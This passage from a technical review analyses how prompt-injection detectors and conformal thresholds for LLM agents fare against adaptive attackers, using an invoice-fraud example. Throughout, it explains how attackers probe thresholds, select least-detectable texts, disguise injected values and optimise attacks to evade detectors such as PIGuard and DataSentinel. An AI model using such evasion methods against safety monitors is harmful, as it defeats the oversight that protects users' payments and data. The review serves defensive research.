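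*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attempts to get harmful answers from language models, warns that a best-of-*N* result means little unless the attempts differ. That difference can come only from randomness in how the attack is written or in the model or defence. A detector without randomness gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked email achieves nothing. The study recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt produced a different response.

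It also gives an exact way to estimate best-of-*N* success from stored attempts. If *s* of *M* stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 100 stored attempts, a selection of ten contains a success 19% of the time. This formula holds even for stored attempts that are near-copies, but the 19% then says little about what ten new attempts would achieve.

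Attempts can also fail together because some kinds of request are harder to exploit. Suppose the 2% average comes from candidates succeeding 20% of the time on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. If an attacker tries ten candidates on the same request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9%, and with 100 candidates it is 10%, compared with 18% and 87% if attempts were independent. This protects a victim only when the attacker is targeting them specifically. An attacker willing to take money from anyone can send one email to each of 100 unrelated companies. If the companies' requests vary independently in the same way, the chance that at least one company pays is again 87%.

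Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the variation in success rate between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests that still resist after *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵃ, where *a* is smaller when more requests are nearly immune. If *a* is 0.25, halving that share takes 16 times as many attempts. If every request had the same success rate, the share would shrink by a constant factor with each attempt.

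A test with a single attempt can therefore rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng, Liu and colleagues found that an attack that makes simple changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one at first but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. These attacks sought harmful answers and faced no calibrated detector, but the mathematics is the same for attempts to evade one.

Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a coding agent under indirect prompt injection. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The first estimate is fairly close to the reported rate and the second is much too high, as one would expect if almost no attack works on some tasks. The comparison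 is rough because the attacks were adaptive, so later attempts may have built on earlier ones.

### Knowing the score and knowing the threshold

If an attacker has *k* candidates that all work and can see the detector's score for each, also learning the threshold would not improve their chance of getting one through. Candidates pass if they score below the threshold, so the attacker can send the lowest-scoring one, which will pass if any of them would.

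The threshold does tell the attacker when to stop searching. It also shows how much evasion they can give up in return for a stronger attack, because the least detectable text may be too timid to have much influence on the agent. In this invented example, the threshold is just below 0.45:

| Candidate | Score | Chance that the agent obeys, if the text passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 20% |
| B | 0.30 | 60% |
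| C | 0.44 | 70% |
| D | 0.60 | 90% |

An attacker who knows the threshold sends C and succeeds 70% of the time. A very cautious attacker who doesn't know it sends A and succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know it but considers every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely expects success rates of 18%, 42%, 39% and 36% for the four candidates, and so sends B. B passes the detector and succeeds 60% of the time, only ten percentage points less than if the attacker had known the threshold.

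The threshold is also hard to keep secret. The calibration rule is public, so an attacker with a similar collection of labelled attacks and a guess at the risk budget can use it to estimate the threshold. An attacker who sees both scores and block decisions can narrow the estimate by probing. Each well-chosen probe halves the threshold's possible range, so seven probes reduce a range of 1 to less than 0.01. A cryptographic design can be public because the secret key has too many possible values to try, but a threshold is a single number on a short scale.

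Block decisions can also reveal facts about the user's data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that a refusal can show that a protected file exists, and that an attacker can map what a system protects from a series of allowed and refused requests.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) also treats the score and the threshold differently. It studies people who alter their own data to influence a decision, as a loan applicant might. The method lets the alterations depend on the score in any way, but assumes for tractability that they don't depend on the threshold. To cover people who know the threshold, the defender can calibrate against a set of alterations that includes the best response to every possible threshold. The defender then has to be able to list what people might do, which is much harder for a free-text email than for a few numbers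 on a loan form.

Hiding the score therefore protects more than hiding the threshold. Without the score or a good substitute, the attacker has to learn from live attempts, which the defender can limit and investigate. That protection is weak if the detector is a published model.

### Weak points of separate thresholds for each role

When each role has its own threshold, the attacker can choose which role to attack. Rahman and colleagues set tighter budgets for riskier roles, but their method allows a budget of 100%, which means no limit.

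Suppose the fraudulent invoice is for €10,000 and an attack on the account field succeeds 2% of the time, so it is worth €200 on average. The attacker could instead put the false account number in the summary that the agent emails to the accountant. If message bodies have no limit, the text always passes, and if one accountant in 20 then pays by hand, the attack is worth €500. These amounts are invented, but the attacker can come out ahead without any violation of the target budget.

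Mistakes in assigning roles create a similar opening. The software that Fan and colleagues tested on real tools got about one role in eight wrong. An attacker who knows which fields it got wrong can look for one that decides where an action goes but that the defence treats as content.

Pooling roles also helps the attacker, because errors can concentrate in one role while the group stays within its budget. If credentials make up 3% of a group with a 1% budget, their own violation rate can reach about 33%. Accidental errors would be unlikely to concentrate this way, but an attacker who has noticed that tampered credentials score low has good reason to target them.

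Even the 33% holds only while the mix of fields stays the same. Suppose a third of the credentials are violations that get through, and no other fields are. If the attacker gets the agent to use credentials more often, so that their share of the pool rises from 3% to 30%, and a third of them are still violations, the pool's overall violation rate rises from 1% to 10%. The pooled guarantee no longer applies because the new fields are not exchangeable with the calibration fields.

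Some attacks don't require knowing any score, because they change which calls the agent makes, or when, without changing the field values. In the invoice case, an attacker could persuade the agent to delete the invoice instead of paying it, to skip a check against the supplier register, or to pay before a manager has approved. Every field could hold a value that the user would accept, so even a perfect field detector would flag nothing. The attacker only needs to know that the defence checks each field separately. A system such as CaMeL, which takes its plan from the user's request alone, is better placed to prevent these attacks.

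### The total variation bound

Conformal methods do offer a bound for cases that differ from the calibration set. Let P be the distribution of a role's fields during calibration and Q their distribution in use. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Rahman and colleagues state that if the expected violation rate under P is at most α, then under Q it is at most

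α + TV(P, Q).

The proof is short. Fix the threshold, and let A be the event that an attacker has altered a field and the field scores at or below the threshold. The violation rate is the probability of A. By the definition of total variation distance, Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed TV(P, Q), so

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

The threshold depends on the calibration data, so the last step is to average both sides over the calibration sets the defender might have collected. The average of P(A) is at most α, which gives the result.

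This averaging treats Q as fixed. If the attacker knows the threshold and adjusts to it, Q varies with the threshold, and the second term becomes the average distance over all thresholds calibration might have produced.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general but much weaker version of the bound. It allows each calibration case to come from a different distribution, whereas the simpler bound assumes one distribution P for all of them. However, it adds up the distances between the new case and each calibration case. With 199 calibration cases, each at a distance of 1%, the sum is 199 percentage points, so the bound is useless.

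The bound also depends heavily on what the defender compares. If P and Q are distributions of whole emails and the attacker always writes something that would never occur in the calibration data, the distance is 1, and the bound permits a violation rate of 100%. Csillag and colleagues describe the same problem in their setting, where predicting an alteration even slightly wrongly makes the distance 1 if alterations involve no randomness.

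Comparing scores instead of emails gives a smaller distance, and it is valid because the violation rate depends only on a field's score and on whether an attacker altered it. Similarly, Barber, Candès and colleagues observed in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) that the loss of coverage depends on distances between prediction errors rather than the raw data. The comparison can be refined further by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which considers only events of the form "the score is at or below some value". *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) points out that this distance is often much smaller than total variation and so gives tighter bounds.

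Neither refinement helps much against selection. Suppose every field is an attack that works if it passes, and a single random candidate passes 2% of the time. The attacker draws *k* independent candidates and sends the lowest-scoring one. The distance between the scores of a single candidate and those of the best of *k* can be calculated exactly:

| Candidates | True success rate | Distance between scores | Bound |
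|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

We can compute the distances by rescaling the scores so that a single candidate's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability of a score at or below *u* is then *u* for a single candidate and 1 − (1 − u)ᵏ for the best of *k*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all *u*. Selection makes low scores more likely and high scores less likely, so this distance equals the total variation distance here and gives no improvement over it.

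The bound is correct in every row, but at ten candidates it is almost four times the true figure. The simple limit kq is much closer, at 20%.

Other attacks can reach the bound exactly. Suppose the violation rate is 2%, and the attacker takes blocked attacks that make up 30% of all fields and rewrites them so that they pass. The distance between the old and new distributions is then 30%, and the violation rate rises to 32%. An attacker who optimises against the detector is trying to move attacks below the threshold, whereas ordinary drift, such as a change in invoice format, has no particular tendency to do so.

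A defender has to know the distance to use the bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without access to the probability densities of both distributions. Rahman and colleagues say that their bound is useful only when the distance is known or tightly limited. A defender can compare recent scores with older ones, but that measures past attacks, and the attacker chooses the next ones after the defender has set the threshold. Recalibrating on labelled cases from Q removes the extra term, but only until the attacker starts selecting against the new threshold.

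## How have detectors fared against attackers who adapt?

Most detectors catch far fewer attacks once the attacker takes them into account, and in several tests nearly every attack got through. The results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets and on the agent, which may not obey text that gets past the detector.

### Evading the detector while still steering the agent

The thief in the invoice case needs an email that the detector scores as harmless and that also makes the agent change the account number. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, combine these two goals into one number for the attacker to minimise:

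total loss = a × steering loss + (1 − a) × detection loss.

The steering loss is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and the detection loss is low when the detector is likely to judge the text harmless. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. The attacker makes small changes to the text and keeps the ones that lower their weighted total.

Writing an email that both evades the detector and steers the agent can be harder than doing either alone. An email that asks for nothing will pass the detector but won't redirect a payment. A blunt command might redirect it, but developers train detectors to recognise blunt commands. Suppose that 30% of a thief's drafts evade the detector and 30% steer the agent. If the two properties are unrelated, 9% of drafts do both. If the detector flags every draft that steers the agent, none do. If the same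 drafts do both, 30% still succeed and the detector stops none of the drafts that would have worked. A detector therefore helps most when it looks for something the attack needs in order to work.

### Attackers with full access

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of both the agent and the defence, along with the exact prompts. They tested eight defences on 100 InjecAgent cases, using two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, as agents.

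Three of the defences were detectors, and adaptation brought their detection rates close to zero in most cases. ProtectAI's classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, caught 61% of the original attacks. After the attacker adapted, it caught 1% with Vicuna as the agent and 10% with Llama. Another detector prompted the agent's own model to judge whether a text contained an attack. It caught 34% of the original attacks with Vicuna and 72% with Llama.

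The third detector measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Automated attacks often add strings of gibberish, which have high perplexity. Zhan and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in the original attacks, so by design the filter caught none of those. It caught 65% of attacks with gibberish added. When they switched to a method that builds more readable strings, the filter caught 1% of attacks.

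Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time, whatever the defence. Without any defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna and 9% against Llama. Comparing these rates overstates the effect of evasion, because optimising a text also makes it better at steering the agent. A fairer baseline is strings optimised against the agent alone, which succeeded against the perplexity filter 24% of the time with Vicuna and 22% with Llama. Strings optimised against both the agent and the filter succeeded about three times as often, at 76% and 61%.

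In most cases, an adapted string worked best against the defence it was optimised for, so an attacker who guesses the wrong defence loses some of the advantage. The attack also did little to make the agent send the stolen data, which is the second step of a data theft, because the attacker had optimised the string only for the agent's next action. Few real attackers have the weights of a commercial agent, so the results show how little these detectors can withstand in the worst case, but not how often that case arises.

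### Good rankings and badly placed thresholds

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) criticise some earlier studies for judging detectors by ROC-AUC alone. ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless texts, not whether its threshold is in the right place.

Researchers tested the original version of Prompt Guard and a detector called Attention Tracker on attacks written in advance. One set of texts came from seven common language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and the other from multiple-choice exam questions.

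| Detector | Texts | ROC-AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Language tasks | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | Exam questions | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Language tasks | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Exam questions | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

Attention Tracker's last row looks contradictory because the detector ranked the exam questions almost perfectly but used too lenient a threshold. A stricter threshold would have separated the attacks from the harmless texts, and recalibrating on labelled exam questions could have produced one. Recalibration would have helped Prompt Guard much less on the same texts, because its ROC-AUC of 0.75 means that many harmless texts scored higher than attacks.

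Jia and colleagues are right that a defender should ask for error rates at the threshold in use. ROC-AUC is still useful for judging whether moving the threshold would help. We can't learn much about adaptive attacks from either measure if the test contains only fixed ones.

Jia and colleagues then attacked Attention Tracker directly. This detector monitors attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input, for a shift from the user's instruction to an injected one. If a model couldn't obey an injected instruction without that shift, evading the detector would also make the attack fail.

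The attack optimised a short text placed between the genuine data and the injected instruction. On the language tasks, this alone raised the share of missed attacks from zero to 66%. When the attacker could also reword the instruction, the share rose to 96%. On the exam questions, the detector missed every attack. Every text that evaded detection also made the model give the attacker's answer, so a model can follow an injected instruction without the shift in attention that the detector is designed to detect. The test used only 50 cases from the language tasks, 25 exam questions and a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

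### Attackers who see only scores and flags

Attackers can adapt without access to model weights. Nasr and colleagues attacked four input detectors on 80 AgentDojo cases using only query access. After each attempt, the attacker saw the detector's score, whether it had raised a flag, and the agent's output.

One language model wrote new candidates based on selected past attempts and their results. Another graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. The table shows results for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one column for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard one from AgentDojo, and the median counts only cases where the search succeeded.

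| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Adaptive attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

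With Gemini, the adaptive attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors. But Prompt Guard and Model Armor had stopped few of the fixed attacks, so adaptation could not reduce their protection much. PIGuard is the clearest example of a defence that seemed to stop a fixed attack completely but failed against an adaptive one.

PIGuard also reduced adaptive success the most, by 29 percentage points with Gemini and 26 with GPT-5 Mini. But with PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. The detectors also differed greatly in strictness, so the table doesn't show which one best separates attacks from harmless texts. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the modest protection would survive if defenders raised the thresholds enough to bring false alarms down to a practical level.

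Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes that present the attacker's action as an ordinary administrative step. Such a note, taken in isolation, gives a detector little basis for flagging it, because real offices produce many like it. The same difficulty arises with the invoice agent, since a note about a supplier's new bank details may be genuine.

Median query counts offer some evidence that detectors at least make attacks take more work. With Gemini, a successful attack took a median of 13 queries without a detector and 21 to 46 with one. These medians understate the work because they leave out failed searches. Still, most searches made little further progress after 100 to 200 queries, which is few for an attacker with a private copy of the system.

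The extra effort matters more when every attempt has to go through the victim's live system, where blocked emails could raise an alarm. Nasr and colleagues leave that risk out of their tests. They do accept that detectors are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks, which makes detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

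This comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants didn't know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a thief emailing a stranger's agent can't see.

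In the contest, a larger share of submissions succeeded when Prompt Guard 2 was on than when it was off for five of the six models tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. This does not show that the detector helped the attackers, because the share of successful submissions also depends on who entered, how skilled they were and how often they resubmitted a text that already worked. Even so, the contest offers no sign that Prompt Guard 2 protected the agent in that scenario.

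### Training a detector against a simulated attacker

If fixed attacks make poor training data, a defender could train the detector on attacks that keep adapting to it. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this. Its detector gives a language model a secret string and tells it to repeat the string while ignoring the text that follows. If the text contains an injected instruction, the model may follow it and fail to return the string, which the detector treats as a sign of attack.

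This works best with a model that is easily distracted, so Liu and colleagues train the detector's model to be more vulnerable to injection than usual. The training is a minimax game, in which the defender minimises a loss that a simulated attacker tries to make as large as possible. Each round has two steps:

1. The simulated attacker optimises a text so that the detector's model still returns the secret string while the agent's model carries out the injected task.
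2. The defender updates the detector's model so that it fails to return the string when it reads the attacker's text, but still returns it when it reads clean text.

In symbols, let E(text) be the detector model's error in returning the string after reading a text. The attacker minimises

E(attack text) + α × steering loss,

and the defender then minimises

β × E(clean text) − E(attack text).

The constant α sets how much weight the attacker gives to steering, and β sets how much the defender gives to avoiding false alarms. The error rates settled within three rounds, and training took about three hours on one GPU.

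On nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% in any combination of tasks and raised almost no false alarms. Liu and colleagues then wrote three adaptive attacks against it, including one that optimised the whole text with full access to the detector's weights but not its secret string. The detector missed at most 6% of these attacks when the injected task differed from the user's. A version trained without a simulated attacker missed up to 43% of the optimised attacks and up to 98% of the handwritten ones.

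The exception came when the user and the attacker had the same task. When both tasks were to judge whether a text was positive or negative, DataSentinel missed 87% of the optimised attacks. In that case the attacker only needs to supply data that leads the model to the wrong answer, so there is no new instruction to detect. The invoice case is partly similar, because the agent is already going to make a payment. A false account number presented as the supplier's own might therefore work without any command.

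Nasr and colleagues later tested DataSentinel independently, with one of spam detection and sentiment analysis as the user's task and the other as the attacker's. Liu and colleagues had reported that the detector missed 1% of attacks that injected sentiment analysis into spam detection, but the new attack bypassed it in every case. The model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

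The attacks differed in how they searched. Liu and colleagues changed individual tokens over 50 rounds. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well. The model made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case, and it found texts that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. Its early attempts failed badly, but it improved quickly once it had a few partial successes to build on.

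The attacker's score included how readily the detector's model returned the secret string, which a real attacker wouldn't know. But an attacker with a copy of that model could estimate this using made-up strings, as Liu and colleagues did in their own test. Training against the simulated attacker made DataSentinel robust to similar attacks, but a different search method defeated it.

Keeping its design secret also gave limited protection to MELON, a detector that runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this design and 95% with full knowledge. Even without that knowledge, the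 search found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run.

### Detectors as one layer among several

Liu and colleagues argue that no model is likely to become fully resistant to injection, so a detector can add protection to one that is partly resistant. One of their tests shows how this might work. They used a model trained with StruQ, which teaches models to ignore instructions in data, as both the agent and the detector, without DataSentinel's training. Their optimised attack evaded this detector 99% of the time, but only 5% of the texts that got through made the agent complete the attacker's task. When they used a model trained with SecAlign, a similar method, 95% of the texts evaded detection and 4% of those succeeded.

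Here the two goals did conflict, because a text mild enough to leave the secret string intact was usually too weak to steer a model trained to resist. Such a text still lowered the agent's score on the user's own task, from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign.

These low success rates may also reflect a weak attack. Jia and colleagues attacked models trained by the same two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, but without a detector. On the language tasks, their adaptive attack scored 1.00, the maximum, against StruQ and 0.46 against SecAlign, where the score measures how well the model completed the attacker's task.

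Nasr and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the same idea on AgentDojo. Against Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injection, their search succeeded 96% of the time. Adding PIGuard as a second layer reduced this to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 38%.

Multiplying the error rates of separate detectors can underestimate how many adaptive attacks get past all of them. Two detectors that each miss 10% of fixed attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent. But an adaptive attacker looks for texts that both detectors miss, and can also raise the share that each one misses, so the combined miss rate can exceed even 10%. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several detectors. Zhan and colleagues adapted their attacks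 to one defence at a time, and they suggest that combinations could be stronger.

### Putting an adaptive attacker into the benchmark

Attacks such as those of Nasr and colleagues take expert effort to build, and Ma and colleagues argue that many are hard to reproduce because they involve humans. AutoDojo automates the process by generating new attack texts for each combination of agent and defence. It keeps the tasks and simulated applications of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn.

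The search starts from existing attacks, and its language model revises the most successful texts, combines them or tries another style from a list. If recent changes stop helping, the search must switch styles. Researchers can add a newly published attack as a starting text or as another style, so the benchmark can grow stronger over time. But scores from different versions of the attacker may not be comparable.

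AutoDojo ranks texts by how many user requests they hijack. This reflects the attacker's position, since someone who plants a text in a hotel review can't know whether the next user will ask for a booking, a price comparison or a summary of complaints. A text written around one of those requests might fail with the others, so the search favours texts that work across all of them. The search by Nasr and colleagues had an easier task, because it could fit each text to a single known request.

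Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found that testing with fixed attacks often made the defences look much more effective than they were. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but AutoDojo found successful attacks against four of them. It reached a 28.0% success rate against PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack. The exception was Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Across all the tests, most defences either made the agent considerably less useful or remained insecure, but some that constrain the agent's actions offered real protection.

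The attacks worked much better when the user left the choice of action open, as in "do whatever this email asks". Requests that specified everything ("pay €500 to this account") or left only the details to a document ("pay the invoice") were far less vulnerable. Attacks on open-ended requests are also harder to detect, because the user has asked the agent to follow instructions it finds in the text.

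AutoDojo also bears on the defenders' argument that real attackers get less feedback and fewer attempts than researchers allow themselves. Its attacker sees only successes and has a small budget. Its 28.0% success rate against PIGuard is well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached with scores, flags and up to 800 queries. Some of that gap must come from the different models and tasks, but it is consistent with limited access protecting the defender. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that limiting attempts helps, since the success rate was more than 13 times higher with 100 attempts than with one. Even with limited access, though, AutoDojo's attacker did better against PIGuard than fixed attacks, which had a success rate of zero.

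### Checking the evidence behind an action

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to judge texts and actions together. It records which pieces of text led the agent to each action and labels each piece as benign or anomalous. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS removes the anomalous pieces and checks whether the remaining evidence still supports the action. It also checks the action against limits drawn from the user's request. If either check fails, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint for a safer attempt.

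In the invoice case, ARGUS would allow the agent to take an amount and an account number from the email, because the user's request requires reading it. An extra transfer requested in a hidden note should fail the check, because neither the user's request nor the genuine part of the invoice supports it. A defence that approved any use of the payment tool would let that transfer through.

Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 attacks on tasks in which the agent has to read outside text to know what to do. The attacker tailors each injection to that text. The ARGUS defence reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. With ARGUS, the agent completed 87.5% of its tasks when there was no attack, and processed 24% more text than without it.

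ARGUS's designers also report that it remained robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. This is encouraging, but they ran the test themselves. DataSentinel's designers had also tested their own defence, and an independent attack later reversed their result. ARGUS also depends on labelling each piece of text correctly, which is itself a detection problem. If a forged invoice states the thief's account number as a plain fact, and the agent has no supplier record to compare it with, ARGUS may have no evidence that anything is wrong.

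## Do separate thresholds for each role withstand an adaptive attacker?

Rahman and colleagues tested role-specific thresholds against two kinds of adaptive attack. When the attacker chose the least detectable of several prompts, the thresholds let no altered target field through. When the attacker kept the false value out of the text the detector compares, the defence, recalibrated on examples of the new attack, stayed within its budget but blocked 84% of harmless fields.

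### Choosing the least detectable attack

The first test used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and a 2% budget for target fields. The attacker chose the prompt with the lowest detector score from several that worked on the agent. These prompts came from attack families (groups of attacks that take the same approach) absent from the calibration data.

A single fixed threshold for all fields let through 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields, up to 3.25 times the budget, while role-specific thresholds let through 0.0%. The fixed threshold missed 10% of altered target fields when the attack came from a known family and 21% to 44% when it came from an unseen one.

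But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It let through 3.6% of target fields in a comparison on the same model with no adaptive attacker, so some of its failure probably wasn't caused by adaptation. That comparison used a different score and a 1% budget, so the matching figures may be a coincidence. The threshold is also a simplified imitation of PACT, so its failure is weak evidence about PACT itself.

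They also don't say whether they froze the role thresholds in this test or recalibrated them on the new attacks. If they froze them, the thresholds worked against attacks unlike any in the calibration data. If they recalibrated, the thresholds were set using labelled examples of the attacks in the test, which a real defender may not have.

### Why nothing got through

With continuous scores and enough altered fields, the calibration rule should use most of its violation budget. At a 2% budget, it should let through on average at least 0.6% of target fields with the smallest calibration set in these experiments (145 target fields) and at least 1.6% with the largest (531). Yet Rahman and colleagues measured a violation rate of 0.0% on five of the six models, even under matched conditions with no adaptive attacker. Those five models had plenty of altered fields, between 26% and 44% of all targets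 without a defence.

A likely explanation is that many altered fields share the same score. Suppose the budget permits five violations and 40 fraudulent account numbers all score 0.60. No threshold can allow only five of them, so the defender has to set it below 0.60 and block all 40. An attacker who finds a prompt that scores 0.58 may still fail, because the threshold could be well below that. This margin comes from the tied scores, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The lower threshold also blocks more genuine account numbers.

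Choosing between prompts may also give an attacker little control over the provenance score. Rewording the hidden instruction changes the text around the false account number, but the number still appears in the email and not in the request. To lower the score substantially, the attacker has to change how the number itself appears.

### Hiding the attacker's value

In the second test, the false value ends up in the target field without appearing word for word in anything the agent read. Rahman and colleagues simulated this attack without rerunning any models, by removing the attacker's value from the text that the score compares. A real attacker would have to express the account number in some other form and rely on the agent to convert it back. Some agents would fail, so the test may overstate how often such an attack works.

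Removing the value reduced the ROC-AUC on target fields from 0.76 to 0.39. An ROC-AUC below 0.5 means altered fields tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. This can happen in the invoice case because the supplier's genuine account number appears in the email and so resembles the outside text, while the false number no longer resembles anything the agent has read.

Rahman and colleagues set a fixed threshold on ordinary attacks with a 2% budget. It let through 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Role-specific thresholds, recalibrated on the new attacks, let through 0.04%.

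This comparison changes two things at once, since one defence had a single frozen threshold and the other had a separate, recalibrated threshold for each role. Rahman and colleagues give no result for frozen role thresholds. Those would probably have failed too, because the altered fields scored lower than the ones used to set the thresholds. The test is therefore better evidence for recalibration than for separating roles. Recalibration needs labelled examples of the new attack, so the defender must either anticipate the attack and simulate it or wait until real cases are found.

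Other defences that compare content have the same weakness. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence based on tracking the origins of data, lists rewriting and translation among the ways to evade it.

### Why a weak detector leads to blocking almost everything

A threshold can only divide fields according to their scores. If the scores have nothing to do with tampering, any threshold that allows a share *a* of harmless fields also allows a share *a* of altered ones. Let ρ be the share of fields that an attacker has altered. The violation rate is then ρ × a, and to stay within a budget of α the defender needs

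a ≤ α / ρ.

With a 2% budget and 30% of fields altered, the defence can allow at most 6.7% of harmless fields. If attackers had altered 5% of fields, it could allow 40%. Under a label-conditional budget of 2%, which counts only attacked fields, it could allow only 2% of harmless fields, however rare attacks were.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen with the provenance score. A user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. Both amounts reach the agent through tools, and neither appears in the user's request. A score that only compares outside text with the request provides little basis for telling them apart, so a threshold strict enough to block the false amount will probably block the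 correct one too.

In the second test, the recalibrated defence blocked less than the formula suggests and still let almost nothing through, so some harmless fields must have scored lower than nearly all the altered ones. These were probably values the user had typed, because resemblance to the request lowers the score. A strict budget depends almost entirely on the lowest-scoring fields, whereas ROC-AUC averages over the whole ranking.

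Rahman and colleagues reply to the high cost by arguing that calibration keeps the defence within its budget, while the quality of the detector determines how useful the agent remains. A better detector would fit into the same calibration rule and block fewer harmless fields. They tried several scores under the non-verbatim attack, and violations stayed at or below 0.06% with each:

| Score | ROC-AUC | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
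|---|---|---|
| Provenance, with the attacker's value removed | 0.39 | 84% |
| Matching of short character sequences | 0.70 | 64% |
| Ordinary provenance | 0.74 | 77% |
| Comparison with a clean copy of the run | 0.76 | 38% |

Matching short sequences of characters helps against an attacker who disguises the value but leaves parts of it recognisable. A real defender can't make the comparison with a clean run, because they have only the run in progress.

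The table partly supports their argument. The best score more than halved over-intervention, but the score with a ROC-AUC of 0.74 blocked more harmless fields than the one with 0.70. Under ordinary attacks, the provenance score had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and blocked only 8% to 26% of harmless fields, though Rahman and colleagues warn that the ordinary and non-verbatim figures come from different sets of fields and are not directly comparable. A defender choosing between detectors would still do better to measure over-intervention at the calibrated threshold than to compare ROC-AUCs.

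### What the protection costs

Rahman and colleagues don't report over-intervention for the test in which the attacker selects a prompt, but their wider comparison, averaged over six models with the provenance score, gives some idea of it. In that comparison, an attack counts as successful if any altered high-risk field gets through. The imitation of PACT is a per-argument version, which they distinguish from a single fixed threshold.

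| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Imitation of CaMeL | 1.0% | 44.8% |
| Imitation of FIDES | 2.1% | 30.4% |
| Imitation of PACT (per-argument version) | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, one threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal, separate thresholds by role | 0.0% | 30.6% |

Compared with this imitation of PACT, role-specific thresholds would stop about two more attacks in every 100 attacked runs, but they would also block or change 24 more of every 100 harmless fields. A bank might accept this trade-off for large payments, but it would be hard to justify for an assistant that handles routine email.

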